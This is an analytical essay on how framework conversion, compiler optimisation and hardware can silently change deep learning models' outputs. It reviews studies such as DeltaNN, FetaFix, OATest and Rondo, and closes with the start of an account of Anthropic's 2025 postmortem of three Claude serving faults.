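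Bug histories could show how far to trust this division of labour. Researchers would need to know who found each fault that changed a network's outputs, how long it had been in released versions and which models it affected. If maintainers had caught nearly all such faults before release, people testing networks could reasonably leave that work to them.

### Practical causes

Researchers can test only the model without believing any of this, because it is easier. Louloudakis explains the popularity of adversarial testing this way: a tester changes the input and watches the output, without needing to understand how the network reaches its decisions. This is one researcher's opinion, not the result of asking others why they chose their methods, but it is documented, while the other practical causes are partly or wholly inferred.

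Testing on many devices is well documented to take a lot of time and work. The 2019 study by Guo and colleagues took ten months and more than ten person-months of work. A server with a GPU needed 3.67 seconds to classify 10,000 images with VGG-16, while the Nexus 6 needed over 40 minutes, and the researchers ran each evaluation five times. They could not convert two of their text networks to run on phones. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and Louloudakis's plan of three networks, twelve conversions, four devices and three optimisation levels comes to 432. DeepXplore's developers, by contrast, did all their experiments on one laptop. It is reasonable to infer that the time and work involved put other researchers off, but neither Guo and colleagues nor Louloudakis offers evidence of this.

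Public labelled datasets may also have drawn researchers towards testing the model. Companies often pay outside firms for labels, as Zhang and colleagues note, but a public dataset already includes them, so testers can check the model's output on every image without extra work. This explanation is an inference, and a weak one, because the same labelled images can test a second framework or phone just as well.

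The literature reflects the separation between research communities. *Deep Learning Library Testing* compares seven earlier surveys. Four cover models, four cover frameworks, one covers compilers and none covers hardware libraries. Only two cover both models and frameworks. The survey also leaves out model testing and ONNX, a shared file format used in many model conversions. A faulty conversion can therefore fall outside both surveys of models and surveys of libraries. That the separation caused the focus on models is again an inference. The focus could also have caused the separation, if people already interested in models founded their own conferences and wrote their own surveys.

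### Did researchers ignore the stack?

In *DeltaNN* (2023), Louloudakis, Perry Gibson, José Cano and Ajitha Rajan write that the effect of the computational environment on deployment, after training, "has not yet been explored". Louloudakis repeats the sentence in the 2025 thesis.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Guo and colleagues had moved trained image classifiers to phones and browsers in 2018, and did so again on more devices in 2019. The thesis itself reviews earlier work on the stack, including dozens of tools for testing frameworks, compilers and hardware. In that review, Louloudakis makes the much weaker claim that the subject has received "little attention". Louloudakis and colleagues were also more careful in their 2022 workshop paper. They wrote that existing techniques had "failed to consider safety violations" that arise when a network interacts with its environment, and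 acknowledged in an appendix that researchers had explored frameworks "to an extent".

*DeltaNN* discounts three of the best-known framework-testing tools, CRADLE, LEMON and Audee, because they do not examine conversions, compiler optimisations or different devices. This supports a narrower claim, that nobody had yet varied all three factors for the same set of image classifiers. Guo and colleagues, for example, did not compare levels of compiler optimisation. This claim may well be true, but researchers in this area are quick to say they are the first, as Guo and colleagues did in 2018 and again in 2019.

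Fewer people probably test the stack than the model. A separate team, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, supports this view in *A Tale of Two Cities*, writing that earlier studies "mostly focus on the data aspect". However, they contrast data mainly with training settings such as random seeds and initial weights, not with compilers or chips. The available survey counts do not settle the matter, since the largest stops in 2019 and leaves out hardware. A fair count would apply the same search to publications on machine learning, software engineering, compilers and chip design, and would need a rule for papers that belong to two groups. It would still miss unpublished tests by chip and software companies.

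The most serious gap may be that researchers rarely use tests of the stack to judge whether a particular model is safe. A compiler test can show that a kernel computes a wrong result, but not whether that result would make a certain car brake too late. There are exceptions. The fault-injection experiments on self-driving systems traced hardware errors through to the vehicle's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also describe work by Banerjee and colleagues, who used a statistical model to estimate how sensitive a network is to hardware errors without injecting large numbers of them. *SysNoise* and the studies by Guo and colleagues connect the stack to a model's accuracy or robustness. This is closer to a safety judgement than a list of library bugs, but it does not cover the consequences of a wrong answer.

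Nobody seems to have counted these exceptions either, so "rarely" is an impression. If it is correct, a developer who fixes a faulty kernel often won't know which deployed networks used it, and the teams responsible for those networks may never learn that they should rerun their tests.

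## Moving a network between frameworks, compilers and devices

A developer who has trained a classifier in PyTorch and wants it in a phone app usually has to convert it, compile it and run it on an unfamiliar chip. Whether the result counts as the same network depends on the standard applied. The strictest standard, identical numbers, requires both versions to return the same scores for every input, either to the last bit or within a stated tolerance. A looser standard, identical labels, allows the scores to change as long as the same class scores highest for each input. The loosest, equal accuracy, requires only that both versions classify the same share of a test set correctly.

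Bit-identical scores guarantee identical labels, and identical labels guarantee equal accuracy, but neither guarantee holds in reverse. For example, two versions of a network that each classify 78 of 100 images correctly make 22 mistakes each. Their labels all match if they make exactly the same mistakes, but differ on 44 images if they never misclassify the same one.

Something similar happened with InceptionV3, a widely used image classifier. TensorFlow's version is 78.0 per cent accurate and PyTorch's 77.3 per cent, but when Louloudakis ran both on 5,500 photographs, their labels differed on 33 per cent. They differed because each framework has its own separately trained copy, with different weights, and not because anything in the stack had failed. For MobileNetV2, a small classifier, the two frameworks' copies disagreed on 57 per cent of the photographs. If both had matched their published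 accuracies of 71.9 and 72.2 per cent, they could have disagreed on at most 55.9 per cent, so at least one must have done worse on these photographs. The photographs come from an object detection contest and often show several objects, which may explain the lower accuracy.

Early studies of moved networks, such as Guo and colleagues' study of classifiers moved to phones, relied mainly on accuracy. *DeltaNN* cites another study, which converted models to ONNX and to CoreML, Apple's format, and found them about as accurate as the originals. Such results do not show how many labels changed. A developer can measure label disagreement without knowing the correct labels, and so can use unlabelled pictures from actual use. The measurement does not show which version is right, and some of the changes may be improvements. Equal accuracy may be enough for a developer replacing an old model with a newly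 trained one, but a developer who wants to rely on tests of the original needs the labels to stay the same.

### Thirty-six conversions

Louloudakis and colleagues built DeltaNN to measure label disagreement while varying the framework, the compiler's optimisation level and the device. They took three classifiers, MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3, from PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), a version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. Converting each classifier from each framework to the other three gives 36 conversions. Where no direct route existed, one tool translated the network into an ONNX file and another translated that file into the target format. DeltaNN then imported the converted network into Apache TVM, a deep learning compiler, and ran it on the 5,500 photographs.

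Of the 36 conversions, 11 crashed, 15 produced a network that ran but gave some different labels, and 10 changed no labels. Louloudakis repeated every conversion three times and got the same results. The direction of the conversion mattered because each direction uses different tools. Moving a network from TensorFlow to PyTorch changed no labels, while moving one from PyTorch to TensorFlow changed 68 per cent of MobileNetV2's labels and 74 per cent of ResNet101's.

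Label disagreement in the 15 cases ranged from 2.7 to 100 per cent. The thesis describes 11 cases as over 35 per cent, but its table shows nine above that level and two slightly below it, at 34.85 and 32.38 per cent. The other four are under 10 per cent, and all are conversions to TFLite. The large and small disagreements had different causes.

### From TensorFlow to TFLite

Louloudakis and colleagues looked most closely at the conversion of InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TFLite, which changed about 4 per cent of the labels. Every picture in the class "walker hound" got a different label, while many other classes had few changes or none. In a sample of five pictures, the original network was right each time. The converted one made two minor mistakes, calling a scooter a moped and a wallet a purse, and three serious ones, calling a cottontail rabbit a llama, a black grouse a bee and a wallaby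 an Italian greyhound.

The researchers then compared the two versions layer by layer. The weights should have been identical, because conversion involves no training, but they differed by 0.0003 on average and by 0.011 at most. The average difference between the layers' outputs reached about 0.06 for a picture that kept its label and about 0.13, in the later layers, for one that changed its label. When the researchers copied the original weights into the converted network, all the disagreement disappeared. This is much stronger evidence that the weights were the cause than the layer comparison alone, which could not have separated a cause from its effects.

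The reason the weights had changed was less clear. *DeltaNN* presumes that TensorFlow's own converter, TFLiteConverter, copied them incorrectly. In the thesis, Louloudakis instead concludes that the converter quantised the network by default, without an explicit warning, and that another tool, tf2onnx, then mishandled the result while preparing it for TVM. The size of the differences is consistent with 8-bit quantisation. Rounding to a grid with spacing *s* shifts a number by *s*/4 on average, so an average shift of 0.0003 implies a spacing of 0.0012. With 255 steps, this grid covers weights from about −0.15 to 0.15, a plausible range for a convolutional layer. Ordinary 32-bit rounding would have shifted the weights thousands of times less.

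Even so, the thesis is inconsistent about which tool was responsible for the weight faults. One later passage links them to TFLiteConverter's behaviour and set-up, and another to an implicit action by tf2onnx. The official TFLite versions of the classifiers gave the same labels as the TensorFlow versions on every photograph, so faithful conversion is possible with suitable tools and settings. If quantisation was the cause, the problem was that it was unrequested, because developers who don't know about it have no reason to check its effects.

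### Six kinds of fault and a repair tool

Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023), in *FetaFix*, presented a tool that looks for such faults and repairs them. To find out what goes wrong in conversions, they read 40 posts on developer forums and issue trackers, and sorted the faults into six types. Three concern the input:

- **Preprocessing.** The converted network receives pictures in a different form from the one used in training.
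- **Input size.** The researchers converted a ResNet101 made for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with the size set to 299 by 299. The tool gave no warning, and 37 per cent of the labels changed.
- **Tensor structure.** A tensor is a block of numbers with several dimensions. Some frameworks put the colours before the height and width, and others put them after. A converter that rearranges the block can swap height and width by mistake, and because the picture is square, the block still has the expected shape.

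The other three concern the network's layers:

- **Weights.** They should stay identical but don't, as in the TFLite case.
- **Layer settings.** Padding, for example, can go missing.
- **Computation graph.** The graph lists the network's operations and the connections between them, and the converter may add, drop or replace some of them.

FetaFix uses the original network as its test oracle. It starts with the input, trying the source framework's preprocessing and correcting the input size and the order of dimensions. If the original and converted networks still label some images differently, it looks for suspicious layers. Small differences inside the network are normal, so FetaFix compares the two versions' layer outputs both on images they label alike and on images they label differently. It uses a statistical test to find outputs whose differences follow another pattern in the second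 group, and ranks the layer with the most such outputs first. FetaFix then copies weights, settings or parts of the graph from the original into the converted network, keeping a change only if it brings the two versions closer together. It stops when no disagreement remains, after three rounds without progress, or after two hours.

The researchers ran FetaFix on the 15 conversions that had changed labels. They used the same 5,500 photographs for the repairs and 10,000 others, from a collection called ImageNetV2, as a check. The table gives label disagreement before and after repair, in per cent:

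| Network | Conversion | 5,500 photographs | 10,000 other photographs | What the repair changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Keras to PyTorch | 83.41 → 0 | 74.85 → 0 | Preprocessing |
| MobileNetV2 | Keras to TFLite | 49.34 → 0.33 | 31.87 → 0.28 | Preprocessing, weights |
| MobileNetV2 | PyTorch to TensorFlow | 68.21 → 0 | 53.77 → 0 | Preprocessing |
| MobileNetV2 | PyTorch to Keras | 47.21 → 0 | 26.44 → 0 | Preprocessing, input size, tensor structure |
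| MobileNetV2 | TensorFlow to TFLite | 9.70 → 0 | 6.32 → 0 | Weights |
| MobileNetV2 | TensorFlow to Keras | 48.90 → 0 | 31.56 → 0 | Preprocessing |
| ResNet101 | Keras to PyTorch | 36 → 0 | 89 → 0 | Preprocessing |
| ResNet101 | Keras to TFLite | 3.12 → 1.50 | 1.58 → 0.66 | Weights |
| ResNet101 | PyTorch to TFLite | 72.30 → 0 | 53.41 → 0 | Preprocessing, input size |
| ResNet101 | PyTorch to TensorFlow | 73.90 → 0 | 56.15 → 0 | Preprocessing |
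| ResNet101 | TFLite to Keras | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | Layer settings, graph |
| ResNet101 | TensorFlow to TFLite | 2.70 → 2.70 | 1.32 → 1.32 | No successful repair |
| ResNet101 | TensorFlow to Keras | 34.85 → 0 | 17.59 → 0 | Input size, tensor structure, layer settings, graph |
| InceptionV3 | PyTorch to Keras | 32.38 → 0 | 15.89 → 0 | Preprocessing, input size, tensor structure, layer settings |
| InceptionV3 | TensorFlow to TFLite | 4.36 → 0 | 1.53 → 0 | Weights |

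FetaFix removed all disagreement in 12 cases and reduced it in two more. It failed in the remaining case because the researchers could only export the original and the converted network to different versions of ONNX, and the tool could not match their layers. FetaFix repaired the networks about as well without its ranking of suspicious layers, and using the ranking reduced the number of repairs by at most 3.6 per cent.

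Louloudakis also counts individual faults, finding 755 differences between original and converted networks, of which 462 were repaired. These totals are hard to interpret. Of the 462 repairs, 430 were to weights, all in four conversions to TFLite, where quantising the network once could have changed every layer. Only 12 of the 254 differences in layer settings affected the labels. Most of the others were harmless rewrites, such as a padding step moved from one layer to the next. Copying the original weights back also reverses quantisation, which would be a poor repair for a developer who had quantised the network to fit it on a phone.

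### How many were faults in the conversion?

The repairs weaken *DeltaNN*'s most striking result. In five of the 15 cases, FetaFix removed all disagreement just by preprocessing the images for the source framework instead of the target. The converted network had kept its original weights, so it needed the original preprocessing. In a sixth case, ResNet101 from PyTorch to TFLite, FetaFix also corrected the input size, an error Louloudakis attributes to the user's configuration. These six cases include four of the five largest disagreements. In all six, the converter probably worked correctly, and the error lay in how the experimenters set up the converted network.

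*DeltaNN* describes the tool as choosing the preprocessing by source framework, but if it did, the repair would have changed nothing. Developers can easily make the same mistake, since they may well look up the preprocessing in the documentation of the framework they are moving to. The mistake is therefore a real risk when moving a network, but it isn't evidence that converters corrupt networks. Without the six cases, nine of the 25 conversions that ran still changed labels because of some fault in the converted network itself.

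The four small disagreements are more worrying than the 11 large ones because they are easier to miss. If the two versions disagree on 32 per cent of pictures, a developer who compares them on ten random pictures has a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one disagreement. Almost any check would therefore reveal all 11 large disagreements. At 2.7 per cent, the lowest rate in the table, the chance with ten pictures is only about one in four, and even a check of 100 pictures would find no disagreement about 6 per cent of the time.

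The rates also depend on the photographs used. In most of the 15 cases, label disagreement was lower on the 10,000 other photographs, sometimes by more than half, but it rose from 36 to 89 per cent for ResNet101 converted from Keras to PyTorch. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023), a shorter paper on the same three classifiers, reports disagreement of up to 100 per cent in one version of its abstract and up to 72 per cent in the conference version.

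All three classifiers are convolutional networks designed between 2015 and 2018. Louloudakis chose them partly because they are small enough to run many times, and did not test transformers, the architecture behind language models and many newer image classifiers. DeltaNN's results also concern only top-1 labels, so they do not cover programs that use the classifiers' scores.

### Optimisation levels and graphics processors

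In a separate set of runs, Louloudakis and colleagues used the frameworks' own versions of the classifiers, without conversion, and varied only the compiler settings and the device. TVM's Basic optimization level does little more than simplify expressions. Default also merges neighbouring operations and computes constants in advance. Extended adds further changes, such as removing repeated calculations and running parallel convolutions together, and switches on fast-math. The four GPUs ranged from an Nvidia Tesla K40c in a server to an Arm Mali-G72 on the Hikey 970, a small development board with a mobile-class chip. In theory, the server's GPU can do about 20 times as many calculations per second as the Hikey's.

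Neither the optimisation level nor the device changed any top-1 label. This is good evidence that ordinary compilation and a change of GPU seldom affect the labels of well-known classifiers. The result agrees with the group's 2022 experiment but is no better at ruling out very rare changes.

The experiment also left some combinations untested. Most versions of MobileNetV2 would not run on one of the GPUs, an Nvidia Xavier. The classifiers in these runs were unconverted, so the results do not show whether conversion and aggressive optimisation could together change labels that neither would change alone. The researchers did not try external kernel libraries or TVM's automatic tuning of individual kernels. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 22 previously unknown optimisation bugs in TVM, so the result does not mean that TVM is free of faults.

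### When a correct answer comes too late

Optimisation did change the speed, but not always for the better. Going from Basic to Extended improved the PyTorch versions' times by 3.8 to 8.4 per cent on the server and by 17 to 54 per cent on a laptop. *DeltaNN* and the 2022 paper both report that MobileNetV2 became 81.8 per cent slower on the Hikey board, which would mean that a task that had taken 100 milliseconds took about 182.

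The thesis suggests that the slowdown was far worse. In it, Louloudakis calls the same figure a relative change of −81.8 per cent with Extended as the baseline. On that definition, Basic took 18.2 per cent of Extended's time, so Extended took about five and a half times as long as Basic. An appendix on the PyTorch versions supports this reading. The Hikey took about 7 times as long as the server at Basic and about 38 times as long at Extended, while the server's times changed by less than a tenth, so the Hikey must have slowed down about fivefold.

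The appendix also gives the gap at Extended as 38,692 per cent, which is about ten times too large to match a factor of 38. The figure for Default has the same error, so the relation between the levels is unchanged. The main text of the thesis attributes the slowdown to the Keras version of MobileNetV2, but the accompanying chart shows PyTorch versions. A fivefold slowdown is the most likely reading, but the number needs checking against the raw measurements before anyone relies on it.

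Such a slowdown could matter on the road. Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres per hour, its camera takes a picture every 50 milliseconds, and its network needs 40 milliseconds to process one. The car moves about 0.6 metres before the result is ready. If the network becomes five and a half times slower, it needs 220 milliseconds. The car then moves about 3 metres, and four more pictures arrive before the result does. The software must either skip pictures or let them queue, in which case each result is more out of date than the last. Even on the milder reading, an increase of 82 per cent, the network needs 73 milliseconds, which is still longer than the 50 milliseconds between pictures. A test that compares only labels would not detect the slowdown in either case.

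The cause is uncertain. When the researchers switched on optimisations one at a time for ResNet101 and InceptionV3, none changed the time by more than about 5.5 per cent, so they suspect that the optimisations interact. They also suggest that the weaker devices had too little graphics memory for the operations that Extended runs in parallel, but they did not measure memory use or data transfers. Because a setting that speeds up a network on a server can slow it down on a phone, developers need to measure speed on the device that will run the network.

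### Converters in wider use

Three classifiers are too few to show how often conversion goes wrong in general. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) used a much larger sample of 1,761 models from the online collection Hugging Face, each available for both PyTorch and TensorFlow. They converted both versions to ONNX, ran the original and converted models on inputs supplied by the models' owners, and compared the outputs. Only 20 conversions gave a mismatch, about 1 per cent. The test was strict, counting any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more in an output as a mismatch. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about that far apart, so some of the 20 mismatches may be only rounding.

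Visible failures were about as common as in *DeltaNN*, where 11 of 36 conversions failed. Some 31 per cent of the TensorFlow versions and 22 per cent of the PyTorch versions failed to convert or to load afterwards, mostly in Hugging Face's own conversion software. The studies' results differed for the conversions that ran. Jajal and colleagues gave each model and its converted version the same numbers as input, which ruled out preprocessing mistakes. They also stopped at ONNX, while many of DeltaNN's conversions went on to another framework with tools that have far fewer users. But they tried only the owners' sample inputs, and two versions that match on a few inputs may still differ on others.

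Conversion takes more than copying a file because frameworks offer different operations. PyTorch has one operation that finds the largest number in each row of a table along with its position, while ONNX needs separate operations for the number and the position. Jajal and colleagues converted 3,544 randomly generated networks, and 320 of them gave mismatched outputs. The individual operations did not explain the mismatches, because the networks that converted correctly used nearly all the same ones. But 312 of the 320 contained at least one sequence of operations that never occurred in a correctly converted network. The converters' own tests covered few of these sequences. Tools such as *Opdiff*, which runs hundreds of PyTorch operations and small modules in several environments and compares the results, can miss such failures because an operation that passes alone may still fail in combination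 with others.

Jajal and colleagues also read 200 resolved problem reports about the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters. The converter had crashed in 56 per cent of them and produced a model that behaved wrongly in 33 per cent. The true share of wrong models may be higher, because users notice every crash but can report a wrong model only if they check its outputs. Not all users seem to check. Of the 16 engineers who described how they deal with ONNX problems in a survey by the same team, only five mentioned testing the model by running it. The survey is weak evidence, since only 4 per cent of those invited took part.

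Users cause some conversion faults, as they did the preprocessing mistakes. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found that developers had fixed 15.6 per cent of the conversion faults in its sample by correcting how they called the converter, and another 13.6 per cent by repairing the original model. A better converter would not have prevented all of these faults, though clearer warnings might have.

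After conversion, developers often run the ONNX Optimizer, which makes a network in ONNX format more efficient through a series of separate changes called passes. Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *OODTE*, noted that nobody had thoroughly investigated whether this default tool preserves accuracy. Their differential tester compares networks before and after optimisation. *DiTOX*, which they presented at a conference in January 2026, reports 15 issues, 14 of them previously unknown, including crashes and losses of accuracy. The issues affected 9 of the optimizer's 47 passes, as well as the optimizer more broadly. A developer who compares the original and converted networks only before optimisation would miss these faults, so the comparison should use the final version, on the device where it will run.

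## Framework and compiler bugs that change answers without warning

A network can be converted correctly and still give wrong answers if the compiler then changes what its code does. Unlike a crash, such a miscompilation may not alert the developer. A permitted approximation, such as the rounding that fast-math allows, is not a compiler bug. Neither is an error caused by a wrong setting, such as the wrong input size, if the compiler applies that setting correctly.

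Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a borderline case in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, leaves part of its work to GCC, an ordinary C++ compiler, and ran it with an option that allows unsafe mathematical shortcuts. Compiled networks therefore rounded differently from uncompiled ones. GCC did only what the option allows, but PyTorch's users had not asked for the option, and the developers treated the behaviour as a bug. Developers often have to judge whether such behaviour is a bug. Of 253 reports of wrong results that Li and colleagues examined, developers did not confirm 93, in some cases because they considered the behaviour expected.

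### How a compiler step can change the result

torch.compile starts by importing the network. A component called TorchDynamo follows the developer's Python program and records its operations as a graph. A second component, TorchInductor, rewrites the graph to make it faster. One common rewrite is operator fusion. Suppose a layer doubles every number in a grid, adds 1 and replaces negative results with zero. Without fusion, three kernels each read the whole grid from memory and write it back. With fusion, a single kernel reads each number once, does all three steps and writes the result. Finally, TorchInductor generates code for the processor or GPU, and other compilers, such as GCC, turn this code into machine instructions.

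Any of these steps can go wrong. Li and colleagues sorted 116 confirmed bugs that had produced wrong results and were reported between April 2023 and April 2025. They traced 44 to rewriting operations and translating them into code, 39 to managing memory, and 23 to importing the graph. The other 10 involved number formats, settings or outside software.

A bug that they discovered themselves shows how a fault in memory management changes an answer. The program takes a table *x*, whose first row is (0, 1), and a second table *y*:

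1. It doubles *x*, so the row becomes (0, 2).
2. It joins *x* and *y* into a wider table *c*, whose first row therefore starts with 0 and 2.
3. It swaps the first two columns of *c*, so the row now starts with 2 and 0.
4. It adds these two columns to *x*. The correct result is (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2).

The compiled program returned (4, 0). That is (2, 0) + (2, 0), as expected if swapping the columns of *c* had also swapped those of *x*. The compiled code seems to have stored *x* and part of *c* in the same memory, which avoids a copy but is safe only if nothing changes *c* while the program still needs *x*. No error message appeared, and the output had the right shape. PyTorch's developers gave the bug high priority.

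Faults in the import step can be just as obvious. In another of the 116 cases, a program set PyTorch to replace every addition with a multiplication and then computed 3 + 3. The answer should have been 9, but TorchDynamo did not apply the change, and the compiled program returned 6. Bugs in code generation tend to be subtler. For example, the C++ code generated for the mathematical function polygamma left out a special case and used a less stable formula, which increased the numerical error.

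### From ready-made networks to generated ones

Early tools compared frameworks with each other. CRADLE, from 2019, ran pre-trained Keras networks on TensorFlow, Theano and CNTK and looked for differences between the three. LEMON, from 2020, also altered the networks, for instance by adding or removing layers, to reach more of the frameworks' code and make differences larger. Compilers allow a simpler form of differential testing, because the same network can run with and without compilation in a single framework.

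Ready-made networks use only a small part of a compiler, so testers also generate networks automatically. NNSmith builds random graphs that satisfy each operation's constraints, such as the input shapes it accepts. But most optimisations apply only to particular sequences of operations, which random graphs seldom contain. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, the paper on OATest, reports that none of 1,000 NNSmith graphs triggered a memory-planning step in TVM. Another tool, WhiteFox, uses a language model to read the compiler's source code and write networks meant to trigger its optimisations, but more than half of those networks were invalid.

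OATest takes the sequences from the tests that a compiler's developers have written for each optimisation. It extracted 942 sequences from the tests of TVM and 2,116 from those of ONNX Runtime, which runs and optimises networks in ONNX format. OATest inserts a sequence into a random graph from NNSmith and connects the two, adding operations that pad, crop or reshape the data where their shapes don't match. In two weeks of testing on each compiler, it found 56 previously unknown bugs, of which developers confirmed 42 and fixed 24. In a separate comparison of five 12-hour runs, it found several times as many bugs as any of the other tools.

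*Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* reports 42 confirmed bugs, of which 36 were crashes and 6 were inconsistencies. It counts a bug as an inconsistency if the outputs differ or if the compiler's internal versions of the network do, so some of the six may not have changed an answer. One inconsistency appeared only when the compiler applied the same optimisation twice.

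### How large a difference counts as a bug?

To allow for ordinary rounding, OATest reports a bug only if the largest difference between corresponding outputs exceeds 0.001, in line with TVM's own tests. A fixed threshold works reasonably well for outputs around 1. But if the correct output is 5,000, rounding in a long sum could produce a difference of 0.01, which is only two parts in a million but would be wrongly reported as a bug. The test would also pass a compiled network that returns zero when the correct output is 0.0008. In a classifier that outputs probabilities for 1,000 classes, the average probability is 0.001, so a faulty kernel could set hundreds of them to zero without failing the test.

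*Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses several rules to compare results instead of one threshold. Whole numbers must match exactly, a zero cannot replace a nonzero number, and for most other values the tolerance depends on the number format. The paper also compares shapes and number types, which can be wrong even when the values agree. Rules like these catch more errors, but someone still has to choose the tolerances.

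### Silent bugs that the tools miss

Li and colleagues measured how well existing tools find miscompilations. From their 116 bugs, they selected 77 that they could reproduce on an ordinary processor or GPU and whose repair they knew. They ran five tools, including NNSmith and WhiteFox, on PyTorch versions 2.0 to 2.7. A tool received credit for a bug if one of its tests failed before the repair and passed afterwards. With this strict criterion, they did not have to guess which bug caused a failure.

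Together the five tools found 26 of the 77 bugs, and the best two found 12 each. The tools did fairly well on single operations with unusual settings, but they found none of the 15 bugs in the import step. Most of the networks they generate are chains of mathematical operations, while import bugs often involve the ordinary Python code around those operations, such as loops and global settings. The tools also missed memory bugs even though they had covered nearly all the operations involved, because they hadn't covered the combinations that cause trouble, such as changing a table through a second name for the same data.

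Li and colleagues then built AlignGuard, which gives a language model the history of a known bug and asks it to alter PyTorch's existing tests to create similar conditions. AlignGuard found 23 new bugs, all of which the developers confirmed, and 14 of them received high priority. Memory management was responsible for 12. These results show that old bugs are a good guide to new ones of the same kind, but not how many bugs of unfamiliar kinds remain.

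### Bugs that depend on earlier calls

Compiling a network takes time, so compilers save the compiled code for reuse. Before running it again, they check conditions called guards, for example that the new input has the same shape as the old one. If a necessary guard is missing, the compiler can reuse code in a situation it doesn't fit.

Ge and colleagues describe two functions that have the same structure, except that one adds its inputs and the other multiplies them. A program calls the addition function with 6 and 3 and correctly gets 9. It then calls the multiplication function with the same numbers and gets 9 instead of 18, because PyTorch has reused the code for addition. If the program clears the compiler's memory between the calls, the second call returns 18. Testing each function separately would therefore not reveal the bug.

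Some of these bugs appear only after several runs. In an example from Li and colleagues, a compiled program should return the next number from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it runs. Six runs returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, so a tester who stopped after four would have missed the bug.

To study such bugs, Ge and colleagues searched the public bug reports of four frameworks and examined 135 candidates. They kept 26 in which an earlier call demonstrably affected a later wrong result: 21 from PyTorch, four from JAX and one from TensorFlow. They reproduced all 26. In 17 cases, the compiler had reused code whose conditions no longer held. In the other nine, the code was still usable, but it used outdated values or structures.

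In one of these reports, a compiled network kept using its old weights after a user had loaded new ones. A company that replaced a faulty model this way might believe it had deployed the new version while its customers still received answers from the old one. In another report, the program produced correct outputs but returned no gradients, the values that training uses to adjust the weights, so checking outputs alone would not have revealed the bug.

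Ge and colleagues' tool, Rondo, generates sequences of calls and runs each sequence without compilation, with compilation but a cleared memory before each call, and with compilation and the memory intact. A result that is wrong only with the memory intact suggests a bug that depends on earlier calls. Rondo found 117 bugs in four frameworks, of which 35 were of this type. Developers have so far confirmed 16 of those 35. Testers often restart a program before each test so that one test can't influence the next. This is normally good practice, but it hides these bugs, which have many opportunities to appear on a server that runs for weeks.

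### What bug counts say about harm

The bug counts in these studies measure different things, so adding them up would not show that compilers are unreliable. *Finding Compiler-Platform Interaction Bugs in Deep Learning Pipelines via Cross-Layer Constraints* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,034 cases from a tool called XCheck. Each case is a test network that revealed a problem, and the problems fall into only three types.

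About half of the cases (1,012) are silent compilations, in which a compiler accepted, without warning, a network that needed more memory than the target device had. The ONNX-MLIR compiler produced 821 of them and TVM produced 191. One network contains a block of 76.8 billion numbers, which would take about 307 gigabytes in 32-bit format. Such a network will probably crash when run, but it won't give wrong answers. In their survey of library testing, Zhang and colleagues define a bug as any deficiency that keeps a library from meeting its expected requirements or specifications. Qiu and colleagues expect compilers to check the device's limits, but others could reasonably leave that to the software that loads the network.

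The other 1,022 cases come from GeneSys, a research compiler for specialised chips, and some of them did produce wrong answers. In 331 cases, GeneSys accepted a number format it doesn't support. When a test network added pairs of 4-bit numbers, GeneSys read each pair as a single 8-bit number. It read 7 and 5 (0111 and 0101 in binary) as 01110101, which is 117, and it read 1 and −6 as 26, so it returned 143 instead of two separate sums. In the remaining 691 cases, it miscalculated the size of a very large block of numbers and so didn't detect that the block was too big for memory.

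The share of silent bugs also depends on how researchers collect them. In OATest's results, inconsistencies make up 14 per cent. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, analysed 123 repaired bugs in TorchDynamo and found 88 crashes, 28 inconsistencies (23 per cent) and 7 timeouts. Li and colleagues found that wrong results accounted for 41 per cent of 138 high-priority reports about torch.compile, almost as many as crashes. Developers may give silent bugs high priority because they are dangerous, which would raise their share in that sample. Ordinary reports probably understate the share, as they do for converters.

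Many silent bugs appear only under unusual conditions, such as empty inputs, extreme values or rarely changed settings. An ordinary image classifier may never trigger them, which fits *DeltaNN*'s finding that compiler optimisation changed no labels. But Li and colleagues cite a severe case, in which a bug in torch.compile kept the large language model OLMo from converging to good performance in training.

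A fault in the code that runs on the chip can change almost none of a network's labels or nearly all of them. In *MutateNN* (2023), Louloudakis and colleagues deliberately introduced 21 faults of six kinds into seven image classifiers and ran the altered versions on four devices. Changes to arithmetic operators had little effect, but changes to conditions such as "less than" altered up to 90.3 per cent of the labels. Some changes to number types made a classifier give every picture the same label. Because the faults were artificial, the results show what could happen but not how often it does. Developers would almost certainly notice a classifier that gave every picture the same label.

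Li and colleagues run small test programs on PyTorch before and after a repair. To estimate the harm from real bugs, researchers could instead run widely used models on inputs from actual use, before and after each repair, and count how many answers change. They would also need to know how many people had run the version affected by each bug.

### Claude's three faults in 2025

In August 2025 a compiler bug reached users of Claude, the family of language models that the company Anthropic offers as a service, together with two unrelated faults. Users complained that the answers had got worse. As The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* recounts, some suspected Anthropic of limiting the models' performance or secretly replacing them. On 17 September the company published its explanation, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), which denies that Anthropic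 ever lowers quality because of high demand and blames these faults:

| Fault | Where it lay | Main period | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Distribution of requests among servers | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | Settings of some servers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| Missing likely tokens | Compiler for Google's chips | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

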